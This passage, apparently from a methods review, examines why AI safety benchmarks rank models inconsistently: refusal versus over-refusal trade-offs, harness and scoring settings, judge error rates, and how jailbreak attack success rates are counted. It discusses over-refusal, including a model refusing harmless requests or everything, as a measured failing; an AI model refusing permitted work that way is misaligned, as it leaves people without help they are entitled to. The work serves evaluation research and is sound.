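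Accurate tests would rank the same models differently if the models differ mainly in how cautious they are. Suppose each model estimates how dangerous a request is and refuses when the estimate exceeds a threshold. For models A and B, the estimates average 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones that sound dangerous, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Model A refuses above 0.5 and model B above 1.5. Model C also refuses above 1.5, but its estimates for harmful requests average 3, so it tells the two kinds of request apart better.

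| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Average, equal weights | Average, five refusal tests and one over-refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (strict) | 93% | 69% | 81% | 89% |
| B (lenient) | 69% | 93% | 81% | 73% |
| C (more discerning) | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 83% |

Two safety benchmarks can rank the same models differently because refusing counts as a pass on one and a failure on the other. Model A can beat model B on refusal and lose to it on over-refusal. Both results are correct, and every item can be fair to both models, in which case a differential item functioning (DIF) test on either benchmark would flag no items.

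The strength of the correlation is evidence that both tests work, because it would be near zero if either test's scores were mostly noise. Desai and colleagues found the same conflict with a different set of models and several benchmarks of each kind. The average correlation between refusal and over-refusal was −0.42, and replacing the default judge with another language model changed it only to −0.48.

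Model C shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Moving only the threshold improves a model's result on one test and worsens it on the other, but a model that is better at recognising harm can improve on both. This may already be happening, since the correlation in the same study was weaker for newer models (−0.30) than for older ones (−0.51), although each half contains fewer than 30 models.

### Telling a different construct from a faulty instrument

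A strong negative correlation can come from a real trade-off or from an inverted scale, and reading the items and scoring rules usually shows which. The requests in OR-Bench-Hard make it clear why a cautious model would fail. No one has given an equally good reason why a model that resists every InjecAgent attack should fail to resist every AgentDojo attack.

A correlation near zero is harder to interpret because it can come from noise or from benchmarks that measure unrelated traits. Two checks help separate these explanations: whether each benchmark gives consistent rankings, for example across two halves of its items, and whether it agrees with other tests of the same behaviour. If each benchmark passes both checks, a difference in constructs is the likelier explanation. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a benchmark of newly written harmful prompts with an average over many existing safety tests.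 The two rankings were unrelated (tau = −0.02), and models moved about seven places on average. When the new benchmark was compared with the existing refusal tests alone, tau was 0.67. The new benchmark was measuring refusal quite consistently, while the average combined refusal with other things.

Part of that mixture looks like faulty scoring, since a model shouldn't lose safety points for producing nothing harmful. Qwen 3.5 models refused 98 to 99% of the new prompts but scored only about 42% on a content-moderation test. *SSP-Bench* attributes the low scores to refusals leaving the moderation program little text to assess.

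Running a trivial strategy through a benchmark can also expose a fault. R-Judge tests whether models can spot dangerous behaviour in records of what agents did, and scores them by F1, which combines the share of dangerous records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that a program that calls every record dangerous scores 0.69, higher than five real models that could tell dangerous records from safe ones. That score implies that about 53% of the records are dangerous. A model that caught 60% of those and wrongly flagged 20% of the safe ones would score 0.68 and rank below the program. The ranking is at fault here because F1 gives no credit for correctly clearing a safe record.

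### Averaged safety scores

An average over different constructs can still be meaningful. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs that need not correlate with each other. Stewart and colleagues likewise accept that an averaged score can rank overall safety well enough for some purposes. But such a score summarizes several traits, and someone has to decide how much each one matters.

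In most averages, the number of benchmarks of each kind settles that decision by accident. Models A and B above tie when the two kinds have equal weight. With five refusal tests and one over-refusal test, A leads by 16 points, and even a program that refuses everything beats B. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that adding refusal benchmarks of the same kind gives refusal extra weight without adding much information.

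Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging it with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench makes the combined score more consistent. The average correlation among the three benchmarks rises from −0.18 to 0.78. But the reversed score gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness, which few buyers would want for its own sake.

The order of some models doesn't depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. In the agent study, Claude Opus 4.6 ties with Gemini 3.1 Pro on three benchmarks and is 33 points safer on ODCV-Bench, so no weighting can put Gemini ahead. This holds even if the AgentDojo scale is inverted, because both models have the same score on it. The order of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 does depend on the weights. GPT-5.4 is 2 points safer on AgentHarm and Claude is 12 points safer on ODCV-Bench, so GPT-5.4 ranks higher only if AgentHarm counts more than six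 times as much as ODCV-Bench.

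## Harness settings that reorder three models

In the agent study, the models swapped ranks between benchmarks that contained different items. In *SafetyRepro* (May 2026), Li and colleagues used the same models and items throughout and varied only the harness. At least one pair of models still swapped ranks on each of the five benchmarks.

The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to run on a consumer graphics card. Two of the benchmarks, BBQ and XSTest, are also part of HELM Safety. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, ToxiGen contains subtly hateful statements and harmless ones, and CrowS-Pairs pairs stereotyped sentences with altered versions. The harness had four settings:

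- **Prompt template:** a bare question, a version that first tells the model it is a careful and honest assistant, a detailed multiple-choice instruction, or a request to reason step by step.
- **Decoding:** the model always picks the likeliest next word, or it picks with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7. A higher temperature means more randomness. For the random settings, each score is an average of five runs.
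- **Worked examples:** none, three or five.
- **Scoring:** in free-text scoring, the model writes an answer and a program searches it for a label. In probability scoring, the harness calculates how likely the model finds each possible answer and counts the likeliest as its choice.

Decoding does not affect probability scoring, so a benchmark that allows both scoring methods has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 free-text settings and 4 × 3 = 12 probability settings, or 48 in all. CrowS-Pairs allows only the 12 probability settings. Testing three models on CrowS-Pairs and the four benchmarks with 48 settings each gives 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 cells.

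### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of settings whose verdict on a pair of models goes against the majority. Suppose a laboratory scores two models under ten settings:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 71 | 68 | 74 | 66 | 70 | 73 | 65 | 69 | 72 | 70 |
| Model B | 69 | 70 | 71 | 66 | 67 | 70 | 68 | 66 | 75 | 64 |

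A leads in six settings, B leads in three, and they tie in one. The flip rate is the smaller number of leads divided by the number of settings, 3 / 10 = 0.3. It is 0 if the two models never reverse and can't exceed 0.5. If two evaluators each picked a different setting at random, they would contradict each other in 2 × 6 × 3 / (10 × 9) = 40% of cases, which is slightly higher than the flip rate.

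Li and colleagues report the highest flip rate among the three possible pairings of the models and count how many of the six possible orderings occur. Because some settings are less common in practice, they repeat the analysis with a stricter set that excludes step-by-step reasoning and the temperature of 0.7.

| Benchmark | Highest flip rate, all settings | Orderings | Highest flip rate, stricter set | Orderings |
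|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 5 | 0.407 | 4 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 4 | 0.407 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 5 | 0.444 | 4 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 6 | 0.333 | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | 3 | 0.000 | 2 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 settings reverse the order that most settings give for one pair of models. On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible orderings of the three models by choosing the settings, or five of the six with the stricter set.

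The counts of orderings slightly overstate the reversals. In the stricter set, CrowS-Pairs has two orderings even though no pair of models reverses. This can only happen because the count breaks ties alphabetically, and ties may have added to the other counts too.

The sixth ordering on XSTest appears only at a temperature of 0.7 and may not mean much. Randomness changes many individual answers. *The Instability of Safety*, a 2025 study of repeated refusals, found that Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. But most of these changes cancel out in an average. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), another 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to between 3.0% and 4.1% of SORRY-Bench prompts at every temperature up to 1. Two runs with identical settings and no deliberate randomness differed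 by almost as much, at 3.0% and 3.9%.

### Written answers and answer probabilities

Splitting the settings by scoring method gives the most informative contrast in the study:

| Benchmark | Free text: flip rate | Free text: orderings | Probabilities: flip rate | Probabilities: orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.361 | 4 | 0.000 | 1 |
| BBQ | 0.250 | 3 | 0.083 | 2 |
| ToxiGen | 0.361 | 5 | 0.417 | 3 |
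| XSTest | 0.361 | 6 | 0.167 | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, all 12 probability settings rank the models in the same order, whatever the template or number of examples. The free-text settings produce four orderings, partly because there are three times as many of them and only they vary the decoding. On ToxiGen, however, the highest flip rate for probability scoring is above that for free text.

The two methods also disagree with each other. With no examples and no randomness, the TruthfulQA orderings are:

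| Template | Free text | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Yi, Mistral, Qwen | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |
| Detailed instruction | Qwen, Yi, Mistral | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |

Yi scores higher than Mistral in both free-text settings and lower in both probability settings. Yi therefore comes last under probability scoring, although it has the highest average over all 48 settings (59%, against 54% for Qwen and 52% for Mistral).

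Combining the two methods can push the flip rate close to its maximum. Suppose free text favours Yi over Mistral in 23 settings and Mistral over Yi in 13, a flip rate of 0.361. Adding 12 probability settings that all favour Mistral makes the count 25 to 23 in Mistral's favour and raises the flip rate to 0.479. These two values match the two highest published flip rates for TruthfulQA. In this example, nearly half the settings contradict the majority, but much of the conflict is between two methods that measure different things.

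Free-text scoring and probability scoring can give different results on the same question. In an invented example, a model is asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles. It may write that nothing much happens, which free-text scoring counts as true. Probability scoring instead compares how likely the model finds fixed sentences, such as "You will get arthritis" and "Nothing in particular happens". The model may assign a higher probability to the first because it is a common claim, even if it would never write it in reply to the question. The 12 matching orderings therefore show that probability scoring is consistent on TruthfulQA, but not that it measures truthfulness better.

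### Three packages, one model

Most evaluators don't write their own harness. Li and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B through three widely used packages, each nominally set to use no examples, no randomness and 300 items.

| Package | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 46.0% | – |
| HELM | 61.7% | 91.0% |
| Inspect AI | 67.7% | 68.3% |

The scores span 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, which only two of the packages included. Each package drew its own sample of 300 items, but this sampling would typically change the difference between two scores by only about 4 points.

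The packages score TruthfulQA differently. lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, while HELM ranks texts that each join the question to one answer. Inspect shows the model the options and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, so the score doesn't directly depend on how probable an answer's wording is. The prompts also differ, and separating their effect from that of the scoring method would require rewriting the task inside each package.

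This comparison includes only one model, so it can't show a reversal. But it shows that nobody should rank models scored in different packages against each other, even when both reports list the same settings.

### Which settings can change the order

Li and colleagues didn't run an invariance test, and three models are far too few to estimate loadings and intercepts. But the distinction between shared and unequal effects is still useful for interpreting their results.

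A rank reversal between scoring methods, like Yi's on TruthfulQA, is best read as a change in what the score measures. Even configural invariance is doubtful there, so it makes little sense to ask which ordering is right before deciding whether the construct is the text a model writes or the probability it assigns to answers.

Flips within free text need another explanation, because the scoring rule stays the same. One possibility is a failure of scalar invariance across models, such as a template that lowers Yi's score by 10 points but leaves Qwen's unchanged. Some templates may also alter the construct. One of the four includes an instruction to answer truthfully, which is the behaviour TruthfulQA tests. A model that gains a lot from this instruction may differ from the others in how well it follows instructions, rather than in how truthful it is without the instruction.

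The study found that harness settings explain 26.6% of the variation in free-text ToxiGen scores, while the choice of model explains only 1.8%. The 26.6% consists of average effects, which move all three models together and so don't change their ranking. Only interactions between model and setting can reorder the models. Interactions account for 41 to 54% of the variation on the four benchmarks, but this figure also includes interactions between settings, such as template and decoding.

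Faults in the study's own software affected the three models unequally. An early version cut off the end of long prompts, which sometimes removed the question from prompts with several worked examples. Fixing this and seven other faults raised Yi's scores by 3.5 points on average and lowered Qwen's and Mistral's by 1 point or less. Individual scores moved by up to 51 points.

The settings that produced the lowest scores probably measured a tendency to choose one label, and may have measured nothing else. The lowest score of all three models is 50.5% on both XSTest and ToxiGen. A model that gave every item the same label would get this score if 149 of the 295 items had that label.

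### Noise, close models and old models

Each benchmark has about 295 items (292 for BBQ). At a true rate of 55%, the standard error of a score is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 295), or 2.9 points. Wang found that the standard error of the difference between two models on the same items is often about as large, so a lead of less than 6 points may not hold on a new set of items. The flip rate doesn't account for this noise, because it counts a lead of one item the same as a lead of 50.

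The models also score close together on BBQ, where their averages over all settings lie between 66% and 69%. If a coin toss decided the order of two equally good models in each of 48 settings, the average flip rate would be about 0.44. BBQ's flip rate of 0.438 is therefore what two nearly equal models might produce, and it doesn't imply that changing the settings would reverse a clear lead.

The TruthfulQA reversals are harder to attribute to noise. With the bare question and free text, at least 15 points separate each model from the next. Li and colleagues also rescored the four settings in the table of orderings on three random subsets, each with 80% of the items. Scores typically moved by 1.5 points and never by more than 3.8, and no pair reversed, though Qwen and Yi tied once. Subsets that share most of their items understate how much a new set would change the scores, but a 15-point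 lead could survive considerably larger changes than these. The leads under probability scoring are smaller, so the evidence that Yi really ranks last there is weaker.

Larger models are less sensitive to harness settings only on some benchmarks. In the same four settings, the gap between Qwen's best and worst XSTest scores shrinks from 35 points at 7 billion parameters to 7 points at 32 billion, but on TruthfulQA it grows from 49 to 63 points. Yi's larger version follows the same pattern. These are ranges for single models, so they show that the harness still affects scores at the larger size, but not how often the larger models would change rank.

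Newer models' scores also depend on the harness, at least on capability tests. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes an earlier model's gain to settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense that reasoning when it gets long.

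Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 coding tasks with three agent harnesses. The fullest harness raised each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points over the simplest, while the models were at most 5 points apart within any harness. Comparing each pair of models across each pair of harnesses gives nine comparisons, and the models' order reversed in six, the maximum possible with three harnesses. But with 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and random orderings would produce 4.5 reversals on average. The results are therefore much weaker evidence for the reversals than for the gain from the fullest harness, which is well supported.

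### Cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (September 2026), the source of reports that harness choices change model rankings on cybersecurity benchmarks. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight benchmarks of security knowledge and analysis. They used each benchmark's original procedure first, then a common harness that kept the questions but standardised the prompts, decoding and scoring where possible.

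Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was between 0.42 and 0.73 on six benchmarks, 0.03 on SecEval, and −0.47 on a set of 100 computer-security questions. When the researchers redrew the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the shifts.

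Google's Gemma-4 rose on all eight benchmarks, by three to seven places. Averaging the original rankings would not have removed its disadvantage, because the disadvantage went in the same direction every time. On one task, the original scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were right, and since the program left unreadable answers out of the total, the model scored 100%. Its score is 0.2% if all 1,000 answers are counted, and 70.9% under the common harness.

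Many of these shifts come from faults that any evaluator would want to fix, but others come from choices between defensible settings. On RedSage-Bench, which has 30,000 questions, Qwen3.6 beats Gemma-4 by 86% to 46% when a program extracts the answer from the text, but Gemma-4 wins by 87% to 59% under probability scoring. This is the same kind of reversal as Yi's on TruthfulQA, but with newer models, a hundred times as many items, and leads of 40 and 27 points. Because the common harness changed several settings at once, we can't tell from the shifts in the overall rankings which setting mattered most.

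### Rankings that survive rewording

Not every change to a test reorders the models. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write 264,761 paraphrases of questions from six capability benchmarks and gave them to 34 models. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, and 15 to 30% of questions drew more than one answer from a model across the different wordings. Yet Kendall's tau between the rankings on original and reworded questions was above 0.9 on every benchmark. (Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, gives the same tau and the same number of questions, so this is probably not a second confirmation.)

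This is compatible with the reversals above. The scoring method never changed, so only the rewording could affect models unequally. The reworded score was also a median over 1,000 random mixes of wordings, which reduces the effect of any single wording. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were too far apart to change places. Even so, a tau of 0.9 among 34 models allows about 28 of the 561 pairs to reverse.

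Models with similar scores can swap ranks after very small changes in wording. *FormInv*, a study of rewording in mathematics tests, found four faulty paraphrases among the 129 groups of questions in the MathCheck benchmark. Removing them dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

The effect of prompt wording also depends on the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on science questions, using 12 prompt templates. The Spearman correlation between the rankings from any two templates averaged 0.30 under probability scoring, but 0.92 when a language model judged the written answers. Under probability scoring, Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the template, while Qwen-2 stayed fairly steady, so a change of template alone could reverse their order. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised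 equivalent expressions worked as well as the judge, with both giving a correlation of 0.96.

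## Judges that err differently on different models

The language-model judge in Hua and colleagues' test ranked models similarly across prompt templates, but a consistent judge can still put two models in the wrong order every time if it errs more often on one than on the other.

### How a judge's errors enter a score

A judge can flag a safe response as harmful or pass a harmful one as safe. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues use these to work out the rate of harmful responses that a benchmark will report on average:

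expected rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

A lower score is safer here, unlike in a benchmark that counts refusals. Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. It flags 180 of the 200 harmful responses and 80 of the 800 safe ones, so the benchmark reports 26% instead of 20%.

This equation has the same form as the factor model's equation for an item. The FPR is the intercept, TPR − FPR is the loading, and the true rate takes the place of the trait. If the error rates are the same for every model, they therefore don't change the expected order, as long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than safe ones. Scalar invariance fails if the FPR differs between models, and metric invariance also fails if TPR − FPR differs.

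*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch measurement, a branch of psychometrics that gives each rater a severity, to judges. Rasch measurement requires a scale to work the same way regardless of which raters use it and which objects they rate. A judge that is equally severe with every model meets the second requirement, but one that is severe only with some models doesn't.

A judge that errs at the same rates on every model still distorts their scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that these errors push low rates up and high rates down. If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, a model that never does harm scores 30%, and one that always does scores 90%.

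For models that are mostly safe, false positives matter much more than misses. If 5% of a model's responses are harmful, a judge that misses all of them lowers the measured harm rate by 5 points, while a false positive rate of 30% adds 28.5 points. A small difference in the judge's false positive rate between two such models can therefore outweigh the real difference between them.

### Equal accuracy, different scores

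Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both produce harmful responses half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected scores are 0.46 for model A and 0.60 for model B.

These numbers determine the error rates. When half the responses are harmful, accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, so an accuracy of 0.8 means TPR − FPR is 0.6. The expected score is (TPR + FPR) / 2, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for A and 1.20 for B.

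| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected score if both true rates are 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Expected score if the true rates are 0.60 (A) and 0.45 (B) | 0.52 | 0.57 |

In the last row, A is the more harmful model but gets the safer score. The judge is still about 79% accurate on each model, so readers couldn't detect the problem from its accuracy on both. Testing more requests wouldn't help either, because the scores would only get closer to 0.52 and 0.57.

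The loading is 0.6 for both models but the intercepts differ by 14 points, so only scalar invariance fails. A real difference of d points between the models adds only 0.6 × d to the gap in scores, so this judge makes B look worse unless A's true rate is at least 14 / 0.6, or about 23, points higher than B's.

### Judge errors measured model by model

Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook one Claude model's way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that language models acting as judges favour their own outputs. Until recently, few evaluators had measured a judge's errors separately for each model.

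In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) labelled 100 outputs from each of nine models by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-5-mini, used as a hate speech judge. The judge disagreed with the human label on 36% of the outputs from OPT, an older Meta model, 22% of those from Dolly 2 and 17% of those from GPT-4, but on only 1% for GPT-3.5 and none for GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20B. OPT also had the most disagreements (28.9%) in an earlier dataset labelled by other people, so its result is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample.

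These percentages don't show how much the errors change each model's score. Most of the errors on OPT were false positives, which make it look more hateful than it is. All of the errors on GPT-4 were refusals that the judge classed as ordinary harmless text, so they don't affect its rate of hate speech. The perfect agreement on the two newest models is less impressive because both refused about 83% of the time, and refusals are easy to classify.

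For current models, the best evidence is more reassuring. The research organisation FAR.AI ranks companies' models by how well their safeguards resist misuse. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked its automated judge against experts' labels on 600 responses:

| Model | Safe responses flagged (FPR) | Harmful responses missed (1 − TPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | No harmful responses |
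| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | No harmful responses |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

The judge misses nearly a quarter of the harmful responses, but at a similar rate for the two models that gave any. Among the labelled responses, the experts counted 49% of Gemini's and 71% of Grok's as harmful, while the judge counted 40% and 55%. The gap between the models shrinks from 21 points to 16 under the judge, but Grok still has the higher rate.

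Nobody can estimate from this sample how often the judge would miss harm from Claude or GPT-5.5, because after review none of their responses in the sample was labeled harmful. The final error rates are also probably a little too low, because Timm and colleagues had people recheck only the 84 responses on which the judge and the first label disagreed. This could remove apparent judge errors but couldn't reveal new ones. For example, the experts first marked five of GPT-5.5's responses as harmful, all of which the judge had missed, but the reviewers later decided that none of the five was harmful.

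Other judges do worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on responses to adversarial prompts and found that the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the response, and that many judges performed close to random guessing.

Simulations with random errors can't detect whether a judge errs differently on different models. Choi and colleagues flipped their judge's verdicts at random 1,000 times, at rates based on observed disagreements, and the model rankings stayed close to the original, with average Spearman correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. As they acknowledge, this doesn't rule out systematic bias. Random flips affect all models in much the same way, so they mostly shrink the gaps between scores.

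*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a capability test in which two language-model judges reversed the true order of two models. The judges graded answers to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. By that key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and the other 11.5, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The first judge's loading, TPR − FPR, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

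### Twelve wordings of one judge's instructions

A judge's instructions also affect its errors. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged these responses under each of 12 prompts. The prompts told it to assess a response either claim by claim or as a whole, and either gave it the role of an experienced safety expert or did not. Each of these four combinations had three wordings, and all 12 prompts defined harm the same way.

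| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Because the responses never changed, these ranges come entirely from the judge. Rewording the prompt while keeping its structure and role moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points. Scores from reports that use different judge prompts are therefore not comparable. DeepSeek had a higher rate than Claude under all 12 prompts, but comparing Claude's 21.9% under one prompt with DeepSeek's 13.3% under another would make Claude look worse.

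The rankings changed much less than the scores, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 between prompts. Stricter wording mostly raised all the models' rates together, without reordering them. The only clear swaps in the published rates are between Claude and GLM-5 under two prompts and between Claude and Kimi under one, and the lead after each swap is less than 2 points. Claude was also the judge, so favouring its own responses could have contributed to these swaps, but the study can't test this.

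Zhang also drew new random samples from the 400 requests to test how stable the ranking was. At least two prompts produced different orders for GLM-5 and Claude in 83.6% of the samples, and for Kimi and Claude in 67.9%. DeepSeek's last place is stable, but MiniMax's first place is less so, although Zhang describes both ends of the ranking as stable. MiniMax tied with GPT-4.1 under one prompt, and the order of the two depended on the prompt in 51.5% of the samples.

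Nearly all the sensitivity to wording comes from the copyright items, which also behaved as a separate trait in the HarmBench audit. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, compared with 5.4 points for misinformation, the next most sensitive category, and zero for harassment. The prompts define harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request. That definition fits instructions for a crime much better than a page of a novel, which may be why small changes in wording mattered so much for the copyright items.

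Holding the responses fixed isolates the judge but leaves out variation in what the models write. With a second set of responses, some close pairs might change order even under the same judge prompt, so the tau of 0.89 probably overstates how well two independent evaluations would agree. That figure also leaves out differences between judges. When Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74, but that design can't separate the judge's effect from the prompt's.

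The study has no human labels, so it can't show which wording is most accurate. A stricter prompt may catch more harm, flag more safe responses, or do both. Only the total in the formula is known, not the TPR or FPR.

### Attack success rates that count different things

Many safety tests report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing these rates. Each score must be a valid measurement of the quantity it estimates, and judge errors can violate this condition. The quantities themselves must also be comparable, which can fail to hold even when the judge is perfect.

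In one published comparison that they re-examine, one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. But the evaluators gave the first method credit if the most promising of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while they generated only one response per request for the second. If each response has a probability p of being harmful, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of K responses is harmful is:

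1 − (1 − p)^K

A method that succeeds on 1% of attempts (p = 0.01) has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts (K = 392), so best-of-many scoring can make it look almost certain to succeed.

The number of attempts allowed per request can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A always gives a harmful response to 10% of requests and never to the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of giving one on each attempt at any request. With a single attempt, A scores 10% and B scores 2%. With the best of 50 attempts, A still scores 10%, but B scores 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. Both rankings are correct, because the single-attempt score measures the risk from someone who asks once and the best-of-50 score measures the risk from someone who keeps trying.

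Best-of-many scoring also multiplies a judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently of one another, a model that never does harm scores 1% on single attempts and 39% on the best of 50. A difference between models in the judge's false positive rate can therefore decide their ranking under best-of-many scoring, even when it is too small to matter on single attempts.

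The requests and the definition of success have to match as well. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from another study against OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline, so a model that answers such requests isn't necessarily unsafe. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, note that some studies count an attack as successful whenever the model doesn't refuse, while others require a response that achieves the harmful aim. A model that often gives vague, useless answers would do badly under the first definition and well under the second.

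### Correcting for the judge, and what it costs

If an evaluator knows a judge's error rates for a model, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the reversed pair, this gives (0.52 − 0.16) / 0.6 = 0.60 for A and (0.57 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.45 for B, which restores the right order. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect test.

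The correction works only with separate error rates for each model. Suppose the evaluator saves money by using the averages, a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23, for both. The corrected rates are then 0.48 for A and 0.57 for B. The order is still wrong, and the gap grows from 5 points to 8 because dividing by 0.6 magnifies whatever bias remains. The same thing happened in Fiedler's biology test, where a shared correction widened Gemma's deficit to Qwen from 12.7 points to 33.0.

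Correcting the judge separately for each model requires human labels for each one, so comparing two models takes twice as many labels. Even then, the result may be useless if the judge is poor. When the same formula used the judge's separate error rates for each model, it put Gemma anywhere from 64 points behind Qwen to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, did better, putting Gemma ahead under both judges, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. PPI++ starts from the human labels on a sample of a model's responses, then adjusts for the difference between the judge's average on all the responses and its average on that sample.

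*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and has a version for judges whose accuracy varies across kinds of output. That version addresses the right problem, but evaluators still need to find out how accurate the judge is on each kind.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) indicates how many labels are needed. The study compares prompts instead of models, but the arithmetic is the same. Detecting a 10-point difference in FPR, when the rates are around 20 to 30%, takes about 292 safe responses per group, and safe responses are easy to find. Detecting an equally large difference in how often the judge misses harm takes about as many harmful responses. If only 5% of a model's responses are harmful, people would have to read about 5,800 responses per model to find enough.

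With too few labels, the correction is too uncertain to use. Crayton had 48 labelled responses for each of two prompts and tried to correct an apparent difference of 11.3 points between them. The corrected estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Rating all the responses in the comparison directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8, though these reference ratings came from another language model and may contain errors of their own. To compare only two models, it may be simplest to have people label both models' responses to the same few hundred requests.

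Error rates from one set of responses may also not apply to another. MLCommons, an industry consortium, checked the judge for its jailbreak benchmark against 859 human-labelled responses. The judge missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, the reported rate of harmful responses would average at least 37.9%, but it was 18.65%. Correcting for the judge's errors would give a true rate of −42%, which is impossible. The labelled responses came from only 15 underlying requests and a different set of models, and they were probably harder to judge than most of the benchmark.

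Maple and colleagues grade each system by dividing its harmful rate by that of a reference system, and argue that this cancels the errors common to all systems. Division cancels misses, which scale every rate by the same factor, but not false positives, which add to every rate. Suppose the true rates are 10% for a system and 5% for the reference, a ratio of 2. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% for both, the reported rates are 17% and 13.5%, and the ratio falls to 1.26. On the benchmark's scale, that raises the system's grade from "Fair" to "Good". The order of the systems can change only if their error rates differ, and the pooled figures of 16.4% and 37.9% can't show whether they do.

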